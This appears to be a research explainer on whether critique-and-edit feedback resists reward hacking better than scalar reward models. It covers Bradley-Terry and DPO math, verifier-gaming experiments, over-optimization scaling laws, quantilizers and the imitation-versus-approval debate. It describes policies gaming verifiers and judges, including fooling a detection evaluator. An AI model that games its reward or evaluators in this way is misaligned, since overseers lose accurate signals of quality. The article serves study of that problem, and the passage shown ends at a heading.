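# Do critics that propose edits resist reward gaming better than scalar reward models?

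## What is the difference between scoring an answer and editing it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. They then shape how it answers requests through post-training, which relies largely on feedback. The model writes an answer, an evaluator rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating is usually a single number. Another option is a critic, a model that describes what is wrong with the answer and sometimes proposes specific changes. A model trained on a number can learn to raise that number without doing the task any better, and it is an open question whether proposed changes are harder to exploit this way.

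### Training on a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the classic recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference data by having people pick the better of two answers to the same question, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a question $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters.

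A scalar reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a question and an answer into one number, $r(x,y)$. People supply choices, though, and no numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_A$ to answer $y_B$ at

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big),$$

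where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the recorded choices. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

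The reinforcement learning step then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to such text. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers.

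A common algorithm for this step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced: the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's reward, minus the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation, becomes its advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with no second network to estimate what reward to expect. (Reinforcement learning texts call that second network a "critic" as well. It outputs a number and has nothing to do with a critic that writes critiques.)

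The number can also come from a judge, which is a language model that developers prompt or train to give a verdict, or from a verifier, which is a program that checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these sources are alike for training purposes. Each reduces to an evaluator that returns one number to stand in for what the developers want.

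### Reward gaming

The evaluator used in training is a proxy, and the policy can exploit its errors. Reward gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues describe it as a shift in probability during training towards outputs that the proxy rates highly but that serve the true objective worse. Familiar examples are long answers and answers that agree with the user.

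Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) produced a very clean example of reward gaming in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier supplies the score.) Each prompt gave the model six digits and a table of rules for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the right answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was right and whose first ten digits contained at least one error, so a model that copied the hint would pass the check and fail the task. The researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell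 in all five repetitions.

The researchers designed the experiment to show this. They planted the hint, included the trick in the demonstrations and left out the KL penalty. Their verifier was also a fixed rule, whereas most of the literature on preferences deals with a learned model. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often gaming happens in practice, but they do show the mechanism in isolation. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is then $p(1-q)$, but the reward depends on $p$ alone, so training does not favor a correct answer over a copied hint. Correctness falls whenever the loss from a growing $q$ outweighs the gain from a growing $p$. In this run, $q$ rose from 56.2% to 97.8%.

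Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record, however long, cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about which accepted answers are correct if both fit the verifier's labels, because both predict exactly the same prompts, answers and rewards. Information about correctness has to come from outside the verifier. When the researchers revealed the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the updates, the model finished at 95.2% correct. This suggests testing whether a critic's text carries information about correctness that the score lacks, which has little to do with how much the critic writes.

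### Critique, edit and revision

Suppose the policy is asked how long a train journey takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. It answers, "From 9:40 to 12:40 is three hours, and 12:15 is 25 minutes earlier, so the journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes." The method is sound, but the last step adds the 25 minutes instead of subtracting them.

A scalar reward model might score the answer −0.8. Training can use that score to rank the answer below another that got 0.4, but the score doesn't show that the mistake is in the last step. A critique is text about the answer, such as "The train arrives before 12:40, so the 25 minutes should be subtracted from the three hours. The answer adds them." An edit is a proposed change, such as replacing "3 hours 25 minutes" with "2 hours 35 minutes". The revision is the whole answer after the change.

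A critic can say that the final figure is wrong without proposing a correction, or propose an edit without giving a reason. It may apply the edit itself or leave the rewriting to the policy or a third model. Whichever model rewrites the answer may ignore the critique or change things the critic didn't mention. In the train example, a reviser could read a correct critique but make a subtraction error and write 2 hours 25 minutes. An error can enter at any point in the revision channel, which is the whole path from critique through revision to the training update. A critic that misread the timetable would propose a wrong figure in the same format as a correct one, so the format of an edit doesn't show that it is correct.

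*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) places text feedback between rewards or preference labels, which carry as little as one bit of information per attempt, and full demonstrations, which carry much more but take a lot of work to collect. A critique can locate an error or name a broken constraint without anyone having to write the whole solution.

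Correcting one answer doesn't change the policy. For the policy to write the better answer unaided, its parameters have to be updated, and there are four main ways to build that update. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the critique they keep, from the full text to a single number. That ordering doesn't show whether a score still decides which outputs the policy moves towards, which matters more for gaming. Below, $y$ is the original answer, $c$ is the critique with any edits, and $y'$ is the revision.

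### (a) Imitating the revision

The simplest update treats the revision as a model answer and trains the policy to reproduce it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{a}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big].$$

The policy sees only the question, not the original answer or the critique. Early studies worked this way, according to Tayal and colleagues. Later ones included the critique by training on $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, c)$, which teaches the policy how a correction follows from a critique. This may also teach it to follow critiques that are wrong.

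No score selects anything here as long as every revision goes into the training set. That includes the bad ones, and developers therefore tend to filter. Song and colleagues write the filtered version as an update in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 for a revision that passes and 0 for one that fails. Failures contribute nothing. The filter is itself a score, if a coarse one, and a revision that fools it becomes a model answer.

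### (b) Self-distillation from the policy shown the critique

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model given different inputs. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes a student that sees only the question and a self-teacher that also sees extra context, such as a frozen critic's critique of the previous attempt. Training moves the student's output probabilities towards the self-teacher's, so that the improvement remains when the critique is no longer provided.

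Lambert gives the objective for a separate teacher, on answers that the student itself has written. Putting the policy shown the critique in the teacher's place yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{b}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$ and $\bar{\pi}$ is the policy with the critique in view, which the update leaves fixed. In effect each token gets its own signal, $\log \bar{\pi}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. In the train example, reading the critique should hardly alter the probability of "From 9:40 to 12:40 is three hours", so those tokens should stay much as they were. At the "3" of "3 hours 25 minutes" the self-teacher's probability should drop, and the update pushes that token down.

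In this form no number ranks whole answers. The quantities that drive the update are the policy's own probabilities, as the critique shifts them. But the name covers other procedures. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes methods in which the model writes out a corrected answer and then learns from it, and in one of them, SD-Zero, the reviser works from the original output and a binary reward. Song and colleagues also sample a full revision, and they weight it by a reward:

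$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y') - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is the mean reward of the policy's first attempts at the question. Revisions that beat the first attempts become more likely and those that fall short become less likely, so a score is selecting again.

GRPO's usual baseline would compare revisions with one another, which often teaches the policy nothing when critiques work well. If 95% of revisions succeed and each group has eight, about two groups in three contain only successes, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Their choice of $b$ compares revisions with first attempts instead, so the policy keeps learning from revisions until it succeeds without help.

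A score can also influence a model indirectly, because distillation can pass on habits that a reward produced in the teacher, even when the distillation step itself uses no reward. Lambert reports that several recent open models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, went through a stage that distils a set of specialist teachers into one model. Such specialists had first gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

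### (c) Preferring the revision to the original

An original and its revision form a ready-made pair, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

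where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given question, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. With the revision as the winner, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

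Each update raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the original, most strongly when the policy currently ranks the original above the revision.

Tayal and colleagues put DPO at the far end of their ordering on the grounds that it reduces a comparison between two answers to one bit, but the pair carries more information than that when the edit is small. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens before the first change are identical in $y$ and $y'$, so their terms cancel. In the train example, everything up to "the journey takes" drops out of the loss, and the pair still records where the edit was made. If a third model rewrites the answer from scratch, very little cancels, and training reinforces any habit that separates revisions from originals, such as greater length, as much as the correction.

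When an original answer and its revision form a training pair, the labeling method determines whether a score decides which one is preferred. If a fixed rule always prefers the revision, no score is involved, and a harmful edit trains the policy toward the worse answer. If a judge first discards pairs in which the revision looks no better, the judge's verdict is a score. The DPO loss also contains a reward, the log-ratio between policy and reference, but standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not sample new answers to find ones with a higher reward.

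### (d) Turning the text back into a number

The last route reads the critique, or compares the answers before and after revision, and extracts a number for ordinary reinforcement learning. With $s(c)$ for a number read off the critique, such as a verdict or a count of errors, the objective has the familiar form:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s(c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

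Here a score is built to select among outputs. In a typical judge prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge gives a short explanation and then picks one of two answers or declares a tie. If the training code reads only the verdict, the explanation can make the verdict better or worse, but its content doesn't reach the policy directly.

Song and colleagues consider weighting the revision by its gain over the first answer, $R(x,y') - R(x,y)$, instead of by $R(x,y') - b$, and note that the gain may be noisier. This weighting favours corrections that helped. But using the gain to reward the first answer would teach the policy to write bad answers that are easy to repair, because revision improves those the most.

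## Why might edits be harder to exploit than scores?

When a policy maximises a score for too long, the quality of its output declines. The argument that edits would do better has four premises. A policy that imitates an edit doesn't search for whatever the critic overrates. A small edit keeps the policy close to behaviour that developers already know. People can inspect an edit, and an edit carries more information than a number. These premises fit best when the policy simply imitates the revision, and they are weaker for other ways of using a critique in training.

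### The over-optimization curves

Reward gaming was a familiar problem by 2022, but it was expensive to measure because each measurement needed new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold evaluator, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold evaluator's score.

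They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no parameters, and the KL divergence between its output and the original policy's is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting gold reward to zero, they found

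$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Gold reward rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

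Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. At any distance from the starting policy, gold reward was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also explain why gold reward falls instead of only leveling off. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting high-scoring answers then partly selects for noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, though, quality never falls. It falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the answers change. For example, a proxy trained only on short and medium-length answers may have learned that longer is better, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

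The gold evaluator in these experiments was a model from the same family as the proxies, so the curves don't show errors it shared with them. The curves also don't show any gap between the labels people give and what those people want. The policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution against extrapolating to policies that can.

### Imitation doesn't search

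Suppose a policy gives a good answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% of the time, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model 1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 8, 5 and 10, respectively. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to derive direct preference optimization. At $\beta = 0.5$, the three weights are $0.60\,e^{16}$, $0.39\,e^{10}$ and $0.01\,e^{20}$, so exploits make up about 48% of the total. Halving $\beta$ raises their share to 98%.

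To follow quality as well, suppose a gold evaluator agrees about the good and mediocre answers but gives exploits a 2.

| Training | Good | Mediocre | Exploiting | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Score, β = 1 | 86.5% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Score, β = 0.5 | 52.3% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Score, β = 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 10.0 | 2.1 |
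| Imitated edits | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The gold score rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, much as in the curves above. The last row comes from a critic that turns every mediocre answer into a good one but misses every exploit. Imitation loss is lowest when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the revisions, 1% of which are still exploits, so the loss doesn't reward raising that share. The critic's failure to catch exploits therefore does very little harm, whereas the policy is ruined when the reward model misses the same answers.

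The example favours the critic, however, because it assumes that every edit is good. If a fifth of the critic's edits insert a flaw, 7.8% of all answers gain that flaw (a fifth of 39%), and the policy learns to produce it. If the critic also rewrites good answers and spoils a fifth of those, the share rises to 19.8%. With $\beta = 1$, 10.7% of answers exploit the score, so an error-prone critic can do as badly as a lightly optimised score. Under imitation, though, the damage depends on the critic's error rate, which does not change however long training runs, while under a score it depends on the optimisation pressure, which developers tend to increase.

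The premise also requires that nobody selects among the revisions. Suppose a developer samples 64 revisions of each answer and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If each revision has a 1% chance of being an exploit, at least one exploit appears in $1 - 0.99^{64} = 47\%$ of the groups, and an exploit always gets the highest score in those groups. Nearly half of the revisions kept for imitation training are then exploits.

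Using edits as the winners of preference pairs also gives up some of the protection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices between answers in place of gold reward. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop the over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Removing the reward model is therefore not enough. A preference loss keeps widening the gap between winner and loser, while imitation has nothing left to gain once it matches the revisions.

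### Small edits and known behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives the second premise an exact form. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

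$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following $\gamma$, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. In the example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks from a top tenth that contains all the exploits and is otherwise good answers, so exploits make up 10% of its output, the most the bound allows. With $q = 0.01$, it produces only exploits. With $q = 1$, it imitates $\gamma$.

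The bound is only as good as $\gamma$. If ordinary actions are often harmful, a limit of ten times their harm offers little protection. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The reason is that the bound loosens with each choice. If a model picks from the top half separately at each of ten steps, the ratios multiply, and the bound on harm for the whole sequence is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the base.

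A KL penalty puts no such cap on individual answers, because KL divergence is an average. In the table, the policy at $\beta = 0.25$ has a KL divergence of about 4.4 nats from the starting policy (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural), and exploits are 98 times as likely as they were at the start.

Small edits would be safer if "small" referred to probability, but people usually mean that few words changed. A critic can insert a three-word phrase that the policy would almost never have written, which makes the ratio in Taylor's bound enormous. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Gao and colleagues note that a well-aimed change with a small KL divergence can also alter behaviour a great deal, while a change with a large one can leave reward untouched. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n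 for the same gain, and concluded that the measure can't be used to compare methods. A lower KL divergence for edits than for scores therefore doesn't show that edits are safer.

Most of a lightly edited answer is the policy's own text, so training the policy to imitate it requires a smaller change than training it to imitate an answer from another source. This is a sensible reason to prefer small edits to full rewrites, because small edits limit how much new material, right or wrong, each revision adds.

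### Reading the edits

A higher score doesn't show whether it rose because of a corrected sum or a longer introduction. Someone reviewing an edit can check the arithmetic, run the altered code or look up a changed date, and can reject one change while keeping the rest.

Checking edits at random works well against the inserted flaw in the example. If a fifth of the edits contain the flaw, a reader who checks 20 has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking edits doesn't catch the exploits, because the critic missed them and proposed no edits for them. Inspectors therefore also need a sample of the answers that the critic left alone.

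The reader also has to recognise the flaw. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball because people who watched it approved the behaviour. Edits to a long proof or an unfamiliar codebase could mislead a reader in the same way, and some edits carry traits that no one would notice in the text. A training run may also use hundreds of thousands of revisions, too many for people to check, and developers who hand the inspection to a judge model are back to selecting by score.

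### More information than a number

Recent work gives a fairly precise idea of how far comparisons can take a policy. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$, and a chance $p$ that any given answer is relevant to a prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most

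$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A larger KL budget therefore stops helping once it exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. When $p$ is near 1, increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

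The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare doesn't know which answers are better. Edits break this assumption because a competent critic chooses a revision for being better than the original, so the choice itself provides information beyond the label. A few edits could then lead to answers that a very large number of random comparisons would never have included. But this advantage depends on how well the critic can tell which answers are better. If it relies on a proxy for quality, its edits will introduce the proxy's errors just as efficiently.

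An older theory covers the favourable case. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users correct them. A search engine shows a ranking, and the user's clicks imply a somewhat better one. At round $t$ the system sees a context $x_t$ and presents $y_t$, and the user returns $\bar{y}_t$. The user needn't find the best answer $y_t^*$ or put a number on anything. The requirement is that the correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in utility $U$, apart from a shortfall $\xi_t \ge 0$:

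$$U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \ \ge\ \alpha\big(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

Their algorithm keeps a vector of weights on the features of an answer. It presents the answer that its current weights rate highest, then adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. Regret is the gap between the best answer and the one presented, and after $T$ rounds its average is at most

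$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $w_*$ is the user's true weights and $R$ limits the size of the features. The proof is short. The presented answer is always the one that the current weights favour most, so a correction never points along those weights, and their length grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Every real improvement, on the other hand, adds length in the direction of $w_*$. The improvements over all rounds can therefore total no more than a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average improvement shrinks towards zero. If the user is still closing a fixed fraction of the gap each time, the gap must be shrinking as well. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

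This result favors edits, but it depends on two assumptions. Utility has to be a linear function of known features, which is a strong assumption for essays or code, and the corrections have to track the user's true utility. The first term of the bound also doesn't shrink over time. If corrections close a tenth of the gap and the shortfall averages 0.02, the bound permits a permanent regret of 0.2, because dividing by $\alpha$ multiplies the error by ten. Edits that close less of the gap therefore magnify a critic's bias in this bound, which is in tension with the advice to keep edits small.

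Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the premise about users with records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions using Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the original, using relevance ratings from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The corrections stayed reliable even when the experimenters had deliberately degraded the original results, which is useful for correcting a weak policy. But a model critic used to train a policy is a harder case. The students were looking for information, so they had no reason to reward the search engine for flattering them, and the engine hadn't been trained against their clicks.

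The algorithm's guarantee comes from the user seeing and correcting each answer that its search produces. It can't come from avoiding search, because the algorithm also maximises a learned score at every round. Scores can have some of this benefit too. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into $k$ stages, and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each, would raise final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. A fair test of edits would therefore compare them with a reward model that developers update just as often. Otherwise, part of the edits' advantage may come from fresh feedback in any form.

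Shivaswamy and Joachims's setting is far from that of modern language models, for which theory has only just begun. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses learning from users' edits as a mixture of supervision, preference and reward. This leaves open which of the three a developer should depend on when the edits are unreliable.

### Imitation against approval

Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, have debated the first premise in the context of iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano proposed. In this scheme, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model. The model learns from this assisted person, called the overseer, and the improved model supplies the helpers for the next round. The model can learn by imitation, copying the overseer's answer, or by approval, maximising the overseer's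 rating of its own answer. Training a policy to copy an edit resembles imitation, and training it to maximise a score resembles approval.

Wei Dai asked why Christiano preferred approval. If the overseer's evaluation has a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computing power will eventually find an answer that exploits it, and the high reward will make that answer more common. An overseer who only has to demonstrate good answers needn't be secure against every possible input. Dai suspected that the successes of learned rewards up to then were partly due to limited computing power.

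Christiano replied that one could keep the policy close to an attempted imitation, much as a quantilizer does, but that the holes would still need fixing. He argued that searching over many actions for the highest-rated one is a good algorithm, and that a system that can't use it will lose to systems that can.

Christiano's other objection was that imitation can go wrong by itself. His essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot meant to imitate this person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as a human would. The person never stacks slowly, so slow stacking doesn't count as imitation, and on most natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

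Similarly, a policy that can't reproduce the substance of a critic's corrections may learn the parts it can reproduce, such as the tone, the headings or the added caveats. Editing the policy's own answer reduces this problem because the policy can already write most of the revision. Christiano proposes a similar remedy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* looks for a way to combine approval, which suits weak systems that are unlikely to fool the user, with imitation, which suits systems strong enough to imitate well. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the person also adapts by doing the task in a way the system can copy, such as stacking the blocks slowly. A critic could likewise propose changes that the policy can carry out, though this would leave some errors for later.

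Evan Hubinger defended imitation because its end point is known. A model that imitates perfectly in every round is equivalent to a very large tree of people consulting one another, and we can reason about whether that tree would be trustworthy. Perfect approval training has a less clear end point, a tree of people interspersed with models, each optimized for the approval of whoever consults it. Hubinger considered this second tree unsafe because human approval is easy to game.

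One reply accepted this for problems that the tree can solve without searching. But people in the tree could search many possible texts for the one that wins the most approval, and imitating them would then be much like approval training. Forbidding such searches might leave many problems unsolved. Dai added that a tree restricted to simple arithmetic would be perfectly safe, so a safety claim means little without a statement of what the system can do.

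Others defended approval by distinguishing it from rewards for consequences. They argued that if the overseer rates an action before anyone carries it out, the risk is about the same as with imitation, and the robot's problem disappears. That may hold for catastrophic risks, the main concern in that discussion, but it doesn't hold for quality. Gao and colleagues also trained their policies with rewards based only on an evaluation of a single answer, and gold reward still fell.

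In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Their conclusion applies to edits only to the extent that the critic resembles a person, but many critics have already been trained with reinforcement learning.

The objection about search inside the overseer applies directly to critics. A critic that drafts 64 rewrites and proposes the one it rates highest does the same thing as the developer who kept the best of 64 revisions, except that the selection is hidden. Dai answered that an overseer's search is still likely to be safer than the one reinforcement learning performs, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and which to avoid generating. The example supports his point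 about the number of candidates, since drafting four rewrites instead of 64 reduces the share of exploits from 47% to 3.9%.

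## Is a score safer when the judge writes a critique first?

A judge can write a critique of an answer and still pass only a number to the training algorithm. Developers adopted this design because judges that write out their reasons tend to reach more accurate verdicts, and a more accurate judge should leave a policy fewer errors to exploit. In training, however, policies have gamed both kinds of judge. In one experiment, the policies also fooled the more trusted evaluator used to detect gaming.

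### From critique to score

An ordinary scalar reward model has to assess an answer in a single pass through the network. The reward model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) first samples a critique $c$ of the answer $y$, then computes a reward $r(x,y,c)$ from the question $x$, the answer and the critique. It initially learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. Next it writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's in the training data. It then learns to score with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, while continuing to train on critiques so that it can still write them. The replacement step matters because the finished model scores answers using only its own critiques. Without that step, the win rate of answers that the reward model picked from 16 candidates fell by 3.31 percentage points for an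 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.56 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with known preferences, writing a critique first raised accuracy by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger. The gains were smaller when the reward model had to pick the best of 16 answers, with win rate rising by 1.84 and 0.89 points. This is very light optimisation. By Gao and colleagues' formula, it moves the output about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, compared with about 10 nats for 60,000 candidates, the most they tested. Llama-3.1-405B labelled the training preferences, wrote the first critiques and judged the final answers, so the experiment couldn't reveal any flaw in that model's own preferences.

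Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a stronger teacher. Their model, Critic-RM, writes several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score, and training keeps only the critiques whose scores agree with the human preference. Training focuses on critiques first and gradually shifts to the reward, because the model benefits from many critiques but quickly overfits to preferences. Accuracy on preference benchmarks was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and judges. The critiques also helped a model correct flawed reasoning, which raised its accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2%. However, the filter checks only whether a critique led to the right verdict, so it can keep critiques that did so for bad reasons.

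These gains come from fixed sets of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps changing its answers in response to the reward. Averaged over the critiques that the judge might write, that reward is

$$\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[r(x,y,c)\big],$$

which depends only on the question and the answer, like any other scalar reward. The policy can raise it by improving the answer or by writing something that leads the judge to a favourable critique. A judge that writes more has more chances to notice a mistake, but the answer also has more chances to influence what the judge writes. Only training a policy against the judge can show which effect is larger.

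### Policies trained against reasoning judges

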